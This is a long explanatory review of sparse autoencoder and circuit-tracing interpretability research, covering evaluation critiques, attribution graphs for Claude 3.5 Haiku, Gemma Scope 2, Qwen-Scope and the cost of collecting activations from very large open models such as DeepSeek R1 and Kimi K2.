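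Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) introduced the three frozen designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with artificial data, in which each activation was a vector of 100 numbers built from about 20 of 3,200 known features. Each SAE had 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. TopK recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

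The researchers then trained normal and frozen SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In their main comparison, the frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

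The closest ties with normal SAEs came largely from the soft-frozen design, the least random of the three. Its directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from their starting points, enough to leave considerable room to learn. The fully frozen designs explained only 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, against 0.85 for a normal SAE, and were clearly worse at editing. Yet in one probing comparison, an SAE with completely random directions and a normal SAE both scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

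Probing and interpretability scores therefore cannot establish on their own whether an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues called their findings a critique of the evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They trained their own SAEs on 500 million tokens, far fewer than DeepMind used for Gemma Scope, so their scores are not a direct test of the released SAEs.

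### Different starting points, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents had only 30 per cent of their features in common. Features also differed between SAEs in tests covering three language models and two datasets. TopK SAEs varied more with the starting weights than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

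If each SAE had recovered every feature the model uses, the lists would have matched. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to break down activations, not as a full inventory of the model's concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee the same features.

### Better labels for steering

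In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen returned to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*, using Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They suspected that many latents had performed badly because their labels were wrong. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They then dropped rare tags, removed latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

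They also tried 20 steering strengths for each latent, chose the best, and measured the result on separate answers. They presented this as a change from AxBench, which they said used one strength for every latent. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the choice of strength may explain less of the improvement than the new labels do.

On several Stack Exchange sites, the relabelled latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. A random sample of latents with their Neuronpedia labels did poorly, as in the original test. Using sparser SAEs made little difference. Prompting was still better overall, but only slightly better on the rating for including the concept.

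The result shows that Gemma Scope contains latents that steer well, but not that a typical latent does. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best matches, while AxBench sampled concepts from the whole list. The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, and the Stack Exchange concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. A fair comparison would require training LoRA on the Stack Exchange concepts.

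The researchers regard steering as controlled damage to a model and doubt that it will replace prompting in products. They think it is more useful for checking the labels given to latents.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found further evidence of causal effects. They used the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to identify latents that should promote a coherent group of words, such as variants of "trust". They then removed each one and, for comparison, a latent of similar strength with no such group. Removing the word-related latent had the larger effect on its main word in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. This is partly because they had selected latents whose directions point towards particular words. Only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models met these criteria, so the role of most latents remains unclear.

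### Discovering unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts the negative results but argues that they concern only tasks where researchers detect or steer a concept they have already named. Researchers can also use an SAE to look for concepts that nobody has named, such as an unexpected bias in a model's outputs or a pattern in medical data that predicts patients' health. A supervised probe can't do this because it needs examples of a concept chosen in advance.

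The flaws in CoLA's labels were one such discovery, since the researchers had not been looking for them. In another dataset, meant to separate human from AI writing, they used a punctuation latent to find that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But they also found both problems with ordinary probes, by examining what activated the probes. A DeepMind researcher commenting on the March 2025 post compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way to find groups in unlabelled data. SAEs may be good at generating hypotheses, but it remained unclear whether they do so better than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

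Marks saw more value in using latents to remove a known concept when no labelled data isolates it. In earlier work, Marks and others had used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions from their biographies. Deleting gendered words later worked well on the same task. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, but still thought latents could help where no such shortcut exists.

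### The October 2026 survey

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from treating different claims as one: that an SAE recovers the true features of some data, that its latents have accurate labels, that it identifies what the model computes, or that it helps with a task. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another.

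Researchers can directly check whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only when they have created the data themselves, and the results depend heavily on the settings. In one artificial test, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with 20 active latents and 23.4 per cent with 50. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so the right setting is unknown.

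The survey's standard for interpretability is that a label predicts a latent's activity on new text, including text chosen to mislead. Showing that the model uses the feature requires more evidence. An intervention can change an answer through a route the model does not normally use, so successful steering may reveal little about the original computation. Removing a feature the model uses can also have no effect if another part of the model compensates, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

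The survey found that results on the usefulness of SAEs depend on the task and on the quality of the comparison. In a test of controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B answers in, difference-in-means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE latents, though the two versions used different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers to start with a supervised probe when detecting a known concept, and to try simple activation directions before an SAE when controlling outputs. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want to discover concepts or reuse one detailed vocabulary for many questions.

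### Many papers, one dictionary set

Reusing one set of dictionaries spreads its flaws through many papers. AxBench, the 113-task study and the 2026 steering reply all depended on Gemma Scope. If Gemma Scope lacks a latent for a concept, every study that searches its latents will miss the concept, and their agreement will not be independent evidence that the model lacks the concept. The "living room" latent may be an example, since DeepMind trained Gemma Scope mostly on English text. Labels can cause the same problem, because AxBench and the many users of Neuronpedia's search depend on the same descriptions.

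Reconstruction errors recur in a similar way. Suppose a researcher changes some latents from f to f′ and passes the SAE's new reconstruction to the next layer. The model then loses everything that the SAE had failed to capture, and the measured effect combines the edit with that loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change to the original activation, which preserves the uncaptured part, as Goodfire's demo did:

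x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

The researcher still cannot see what that part contains.

Testing a second dictionary helps show whether a result holds beyond the first. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments with Llama Scope, which a different team made for a different model. To find out whether a result depends on the dictionary alone, researchers would need several SAEs for the same model, trained from different starting points or on different text. They can train their own for a single layer, as Korznikov and colleagues did in about 12 hours per SAE on one GPU, but repeating a full set is much harder. Because Gemma Scope's training text is proprietary, Jørgensen and Hansen could not establish whether it included Stack Exchange posts, which might have made their tags easier to match.

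### No comparable test of closed models

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 have had no comparable outside test, because only Anthropic and OpenAI have both the SAEs and the models. The results from Gemma and Llama may not apply to the Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries, which were wider and described more capable models. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that worries about powerful frontier models, which are often closed, motivate much of interpretability research.

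Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain one result from Anthropic, which had reported in October 2024 that classifiers using SAE latents slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Anthropic had used each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a prompt for the SAE classifiers, and the highest value of each activation entry for the ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues considered the ordinary classifiers a weak baseline, because a single entry of an activation usually has no meaning of its own.

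On 60 of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, SAE probes that used every token beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for SAE probes that used only the last token. When the researchers let the ordinary probes learn how much weight to give each token, the all-token SAE probes won 8.7 per cent of the time. Anthropic's single dataset could have been one of the few on which SAE probes win, but the researchers could not check because they had no access to it.

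## Circuit tracing, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, 2025 to 2026

Most work with Gemma Scope and Llama Scope examined latents one at a time. Finding a latent for Texas suggests that a model represents the concept, but it doesn't show what activated the latent or how the latent led to an answer. On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing these steps and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported the results.

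The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model computed its next token on a single prompt. Most nodes are features active on that prompt, and the links show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

### How to build an attribution graph

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of the model's MLP blocks together by letting each latent write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

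a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, a_ℓ holds the activations of the latents that read from layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of the MLP output. Each D is a separate decoder matrix, so a latent in an early layer needs many decoder vectors. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which an average of about 235 were active per token.

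Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because a model often strengthens the same concept in several layers in a row. Separate transcoders for each layer represent this as a long chain of near-identical latents, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one. In one example, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

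The transcoder only approximates the MLP blocks. When the researchers replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer research model with its approximation, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50 per cent of test prompts. To explain a prompt, they therefore add back the difference between each block's true output and the approximation. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no interpretation. They also fix the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from the model's real run.

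The correction guarantees that the system's output exactly matches the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the two reach that output in the same way.

Fixing the attention patterns and rescaling factors makes the links easy to calculate. A latent's input, before its threshold applies, is then the sum of contributions from earlier latents, the words of the prompt and the error nodes. The strength of the link from one latent to another is the first latent's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If a Texas latent has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" latent is 0.5, the link has a strength of 2.

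A feature can also affect the output indirectly, through other features. To measure its total influence, the researchers convert the links into each node to shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether a link is positive or negative. They then multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths. Suppose that the output "Austin" gets 60 per cent of its input from a Texas latent and 10 per cent directly from a Dallas latent, and that the Texas latent gets half of its input from the Dallas latent. The influence of the Dallas latent is

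0.10 + (0.60 × 0.50) = 0.40

If A is the matrix of all the shares, the sum A + A² + A³ + … gives the same calculation for every pair of nodes. Each power covers paths with one more link than the one before.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is to prune the graph. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the links responsible for about 98 per cent of the influence in the graph that remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 links. The researchers then label each remaining feature by reading the text that activates it, and group similar features by hand.

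The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change the features' activations in that model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. A group of features for Dallas activated a group for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A weaker "shortcut" ran directly from Dallas to "Austin".

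They then suppressed the Dallas features in Claude. This weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Claude answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued with something other than a capital.

In the most direct test, the researchers ran a second prompt about Oakland and found the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this change, so the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state. Similar swaps worked with places that are not American states, but some required stronger interventions.

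### When the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies are among these successes, and even they explain only a small part of what Claude computes. The estimate is the method developers' own judgement, since no outsider could run the method on Claude.

The systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the corrected system and in the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones.

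Some of the intervention evidence is also partly circular. The technique used on Claude holds the early layers at their altered values, so the results in those layers automatically match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to changes in Claude's answers, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

A simpler graph can also leave out real steps. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…", separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so if the model does use this loop, the graph omits it.

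The method fixes the attention patterns, so it shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. It therefore cannot fully explain any behaviour that depends mainly on where the model attends. In July, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to attention patterns.

### The open circuit tracer

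Anthropic kept Claude and its transcoder private, but outsiders could apply the method to open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for this on 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two Anthropic fellows, wrote it with mentoring from Ameisen and Lindsey, and Decode Research built a version for Neuronpedia. The first release supported Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders from Gemma Scope for the Gemma model.

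A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) leaves their decoders on disk and loads the parts it needs. This lets a graph for Gemma 2 2B fit on a GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory, which Google offers free through Colab. Larger models need up to 40 gigabytes. By November 2025 the library supported Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

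The library does not train transcoders, because many other libraries do and the training is expensive. An outsider can therefore trace a new model only after someone has trained a transcoder for each of its MLP blocks.

### What researchers reproduced on small models

Hanna and colleagues reproduced the Dallas result in Gemma 2 2B. They found Texas features in the model's graph and repeated the California swap, multiplying the activations of the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 per cent to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 per cent.

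They also reproduced in Gemma a finding from Claude, that some features represent the concept the model is about to express and others represent the language of the answer. For the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Gemma's graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the Spanish features, Gemma continued in English, still about basketball.

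These results came from people working with the original authors. Other groups wrote their own versions of the method. EleutherAI released a separate library, and Goodfire built an internal version to study GPT-2. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, including Lindsey and Ameisen, later wrote a joint report.

Goodfire used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should be followed by a number above 11. Goodfire's graph contained some features that promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and others that promoted large numbers whatever the year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. An earlier study of the same behaviour in GPT-2 had described a more general mechanism. Goodfire's researchers thought the narrow features probably resulted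 from the way sparse transcoders divide up a computation.

Arithmetic raises the same problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with a form of trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show many "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can break up geometric structures like the helix while still giving the right outputs. A graph also records only one calculation, such as 57 + 39, so researchers have to compare graphs from many related prompts to find the general procedure for adding two numbers.

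According to the joint report, error nodes also block the important paths in many graphs, and the behaviours found in small models are often less interesting than those in Claude. Users of the public tools had nonetheless made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the report. Hanna and colleagues noted that nobody had yet used circuits to study refusals, jailbreaks or misleading written reasoning systematically, although the Claude paper had included case studies of all three.

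### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which provided the new transcoders that larger open models needed. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The first Gemma Scope covered only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Tool | Layers | Gemma 3 sizes | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs for attention output, MLP output and residual stream | All | All | 16,000 and 262,000 |
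| Transcoders, with and without a skip connection | All | All | 16,000 and 262,000 |
| Extra SAEs and transcoders | Four, each on its own | All | 16,000 to 262,000, and 1 million for the residual stream |
| Crosscoders | Four together | All | 65,000 to 1 million |
| Cross-layer transcoders | All together | 270M and 1B | 262,000 and 524,000 |

Gemma Scope 2 was, by its developers' account, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI company. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much as the first Gemma Scope required. They trained more than a trillion parameters in total, about six times as many as in Llama Scope.

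A crosscoder is an SAE that covers several layers at once. The crosscoders in this release cover four layers, between 25 and 85 per cent of the way through the model. Each latent reads the residual stream at one of these layers and helps to reconstruct it there and at any later layers in the set. A crosscoder can represent a concept that persists across several layers with one latent, whereas separate SAEs would each need their own. But it skips most of the layers in between, so it can't show each step of a computation.

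The SAEs also use Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls. Ordinary SAEs are trained to reconstruct an activation only from their full list of latents, while Matryoshka SAEs are also trained to reconstruct it from just the first part of the list, from a longer part, and so on. This encourages the early latents to represent broad, common concepts and leaves details to later ones.

The aim is to reduce feature absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over part of a broader latent's role. For example, an SAE's animal latent might fail to activate on dogs because a dog latent already covers them. A researcher relying on the animal latent would unknowingly miss those cases. McDougall and colleagues confirmed that latents earlier in the list tended to be active more often, as intended, but left open whether the method solves the related problem of broad concepts splitting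 into narrower ones.

Every tool has a second version for the chat model of the same size. The team made these versions by further training the base-model SAEs on conversations made up of real users' prompts, taken from two public collections, and Gemma's own replies. The first release had relied mostly on base-model SAEs, which Goodfire had warned could miss features that matter in chat.

For some settings, the release also includes SAEs trained from different random starting points. Outside researchers can use these to check whether a finding depends on a particular SAE, which they could not easily do with the first Gemma Scope. They still cannot exactly reproduce the base-model SAEs' training, because the text came from the same undisclosed mix as Gemma 3's pretraining data.

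McDougall and colleagues measured reconstruction quality, how often latents activate, and how well a language model can explain them. They did not repeat the probing and steering tests on which the first Gemma Scope had often lost to simpler methods, but suggested such comparisons as a project for others, so it is too early to say whether Matryoshka training makes the new SAEs more useful for those tasks.

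Skip connections handle the linear part of an MLP block's computation, and the evidence on their benefits conflicts. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends them without reservation. In the technical paper, they improved reconstruction, and graphs made with them captured more influence with fewer nodes, but the graph comparison used a single prompt. The joint report tested 260 prompts on GPT-2 and found that skip connections improved reconstruction without explaining more of the output, though they gave some benefit in Llama 3.2 1B. DeepMind released versions with and without skip connections for Gemma 3, so researchers can compare the two.

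### Why the cross-layer transcoders stop at 1 billion parameters

The number of decoder vectors grows quickly with depth. In a model with L layers, a latent in the first layer writes to L MLP outputs, one in the second writes to L − 1, and one in the last writes to a single output. If each layer has the same number of latents, the average is (L + 1)/2, so

decoder parameters = total latents × length of residual stream × (L + 1)/2

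When each layer has the same number of latents, the total also grows with the number of layers, L, so the parameter count grows roughly with L². *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) gives the dimensions needed to compare the 1B and 27B models.

| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 62 |
| Length of residual stream | 1,152 | 5,376 |
| Total latents, with 16,384 per layer | 425,984 | 1,015,808 |
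| Average outputs per latent | 13.5 | 31.5 |
| Decoder parameters, separate transcoders | 0.5 billion | 5.5 billion |
| Decoder parameters, cross-layer transcoder | 6.6 billion | 172 billion |

With 262,144 latents per layer, the width of DeepMind's wider single-layer transcoders, the decoders for the 27B model would have about 2.75 trillion parameters, more than twice the approximate total for all of Gemma Scope 2.

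Researchers can train separate transcoders one layer at a time, but they have to train all the layers of a cross-layer transcoder together, which makes memory a particular problem. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues recommend storing each parameter in two bytes, plus two four-byte values for the training algorithm. At ten bytes per parameter, the decoders in the table need about 66 gigabytes for the 1B model and 1.7 terabytes for the 27B model. The 1B model's decoders would just fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU, while the 27B model's would fill more than 20, before counting anything else held in memory.

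McDougall and colleagues reduced computation by skipping inactive latents, and split the decoders across many processors. They also initialized each multi-layer tool with latents from the trained single-layer ones, leaving out later latents that duplicated earlier ones. Even so, they said multi-layer tools took much more computing resources to train. They don't say why they stopped at 1 billion parameters, but this is the most likely reason.

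Cross-layer transcoders can be trained for models larger than Gemma 3 1B. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. The Anthropic fellows trained two for Gemma 2 2B. By 2026, according to the *circuit-tracer* library's PyPI page, one also existed for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. That model has 20 billion parameters but only 24 layers, two fewer than Gemma 3 1B, so its depth adds less to the training compute than its size suggests.

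Outside researchers can still trace circuits in the larger Gemma 3 models with the separate transcoders, which the library supports for models up to 27B. The resulting graphs tend to have longer paths, and the software for these models is slower and still experimental. Google DeepMind suggests using the narrower transcoders because the compute needed for a graph can become very large in bigger models.

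### Qwen-Scope

In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of seven of its own open-weight models (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026).

| Model | Layers | Length of residual stream | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 5,120 | 81,920 |
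| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 32,768 or 131,072 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 32,768 or 131,072 |

The team trained two groups of TopK SAEs for each model, one with 50 active latents per token and one with 100, for a total of 14 groups and 544 SAEs across all layers. Six of the models are base models, and the seventh, Qwen3.5 27B, is the chat version. As with Gemma Scope 2, the training text came from the developer's private pretraining data, so outsiders can use the SAEs but cannot reproduce their training.

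The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts. The model uses only a few experts for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token.

This design keeps residual-stream SAEs relatively small. The residual stream is as wide in Qwen3 1.7B as in Qwen3 30B-A3B, so an SAE with a given number of features has the same number of parameters for either model. The SAE shows which features are present after a layer, but not which experts added them. Qwen-Scope also lacks transcoders, so researchers who want to build attribution graphs for Qwen models need the ones that Hanna and colleagues trained for the smaller Qwen3 models.

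### Using SAEs to develop Qwen

The Qwen team wanted to show that SAEs could help developers improve a model as well as explain it. One problem they worked on was code-switching, in which a model unexpectedly includes Chinese in its answer to an English question. The team ranked the latents in one such answer by activation and found a strongly active one for Chinese text. Suppressing that latent removed the Chinese from the answer. In another example, activating a latent for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style.

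These two examples show that the latents can affect the output, but not how reliably. Steering also requires someone to intervene every time the model runs. The team therefore fine-tuned the model with an extra penalty when latents for an unwanted language became active. They wanted the finished model to switch languages less often without intervention.

Endless repetition required a different approach. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, so it can teach a model to avoid a fault only if the fault appears during training. Models rarely get stuck repeating themselves, so there are few bad examples to penalise. The team strengthened latents associated with repetition to make the model produce repetitive answers, then used those answers in training.

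The team also built a classifier for toxic text by finding latents that were more active on toxic examples and applying a simple rule based on them. It then tested whether latents found with English examples could identify toxic text in other languages. If so, developers would need fewer labelled examples in each language. Transfer needs to be tested separately for each concept, since the "living room" latent in Gemma Scope failed on French translations. Ordinary probes are also a strong baseline for any such classifier, since they usually did at least as well as SAE probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests.

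The team also used SAEs to study benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to compare models, by recording which latents each question activated. If most questions in a benchmark activate the same latents, developers may be able to drop many of the questions without changing how models rank. If two benchmarks activate largely the same latents, they may test the same abilities. This analysis could save money because it requires running one model with an SAE instead of many models on every question. However, two questions can activate similar latents and still differ in difficulty.

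### What the developers wanted from these releases

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 mainly for AI safety research. McDougall and colleagues hoped outsiders would use it to study jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy, and to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal state. The team had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority after disappointing results in March 2025, but still considered the tools useful to others. Anthropic also presented its circuit tracer as a way for more people to study how models work, and asked them to extend the method.

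The Qwen team also invited outside research, but focused more on model development. These aims help explain what each dictionary set contains. DeepMind included transcoders, crosscoders and chat versions because it wanted researchers to trace complex behaviour through a model. Steering, classification and the training methods in *Qwen-Scope* need only residual-stream latents.

Both sets cover only the models their developers chose, and the developers soon release newer models. In July 2026, the Gemma Scope web page still listed the Gemma 3 tools as the latest and did not mention a set for Gemma 4. Without one, researchers who want to study Gemma 4 with SAEs have to train their own or find a set from another group.

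## The cost of studying trillion-parameter open models

The dictionary sets that Google and Alibaba released by April 2026 cover models only up to about 35 billion parameters. Anyone could download far larger models by then, and some were nearly as capable as the best closed ones. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5 on a group of benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, scored 94.1. A month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its intermediate steps before answering.

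*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) recorded the largest open-weight model used in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25 per cent. Better open models already existed, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected that engineering and hardware were part of the obstacle. Some researchers probably chose small models so they could compare their results with earlier ones, as many did with GPT-2 small.

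Other sciences show a similar gap. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the average large pretrained model built in 2024 had 6.9 times as many parameters as the average one that scientists used. In 2015, the models scientists used were on average larger than those developers were building.

### Two SAEs for DeepSeek R1

R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. In April 2025, Goodfire trained two SAEs on R1 using its own software for running very large models, and published both. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model, and for any model of this size. Goodfire trained one on a general set of reasoning problems, which it also published, and the other on a public collection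 of mathematics problems. The published SAEs cover layer 37 of R1's 61 layers.

Some of the latents respond to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, where the model abandons one approach and tries another. Goodfire expected that most independent researchers could not run R1, so it also published databases of the text that activates each latent most strongly. Researchers without the hardware could at least read these examples, as outsiders had done with OpenAI's examples from GPT-4.

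In Goodfire's steering experiments, changing a latent starting at the first word of R1's reasoning had no useful effect. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95 per cent of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggested that R1 treats this opening as part of the prompt. Some tokens near the end of the opening also had unusually strong activations, which Goodfire normally saw at the start of a model's response.

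The other oddity appeared when Goodfire steered R1 too strongly. In most models, this makes the output focus excessively on the strengthened concept and then become incoherent. With some latents, R1 first returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire hypothesised that R1 detects its own confusion and corrects itself, as it does when a line of reasoning fails. If so, suppressing an unwanted behaviour could be harder in a reasoning model than in an ordinary one. Goodfire had not systematically studied how often either effect occurs or what causes it, so other researchers could follow up on both.

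### Collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

In July 2025 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model. According to AIwire's *China's Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025), it has one trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time. A reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, followed later that year and stores its weights as four-bit numbers. Willison, in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, thought this was why the download had shrunk from 1.03 terabytes to 594 gigabytes.

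Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company collected enough activations from this model to train an SAE. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a useful SAE on a smaller model, but a model of this size requires billions. It collected activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. The job would have taken 347 days at 100 tokens per second, a speed Goodfire gives as an example of a simple set-up.

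Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, a free inference server. Inference servers are programs that run models for many users at once and keep the GPUs as busy as possible. They don't normally save activations, and the optimizations that make them fast also make activations hard to collect.

Goodfire first prepared complete texts, so Kimi only had to process them. A model can process many tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it generates new text one token at a time, which is much slower.

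Each copy of Kimi ran on eight GPUs, which shared the calculations within every layer. Copying activations at an arbitrary point would give eight partial results. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the MLP block added its output, when the GPUs had already combined their partial results.

Writing activations to disk is far slower than running Kimi, so doing it directly would have stalled the model. Instead, the modified server quickly copied each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, and Kimi then continued running. A second process moved the copy to the computer's main memory, and a third compressed it and saved it to disk.

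The last process also had to match each activation to its original document and position, because SGLang saves time by joining unrelated texts into one sequence and cutting long documents into pieces. Without a record of these matches, nobody could look up the passages that activate a latent.

### What the run would cost

With these changes, one machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. The total time follows from that speed:

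3,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 14,000 tokens per second ≈ 214,000 seconds ≈ 59.5 hours on one machine

59.5 hours ÷ 10 machines ≈ 6 hours

59.5 hours × 8 GPUs ≈ 476 GPU-hours

Goodfire does not name the GPUs it used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that renting an Nvidia H100 in mid-October 2026 cost $2.74 per hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At those rates, 476 GPU-hours would cost about $1,300 to $1,700. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 46 gigabytes for everything besides Kimi's weights, so Goodfire may have used GPUs with more memory. Nvidia's newer B200 cost $9.52 per hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which would bring the total to about $4,500.

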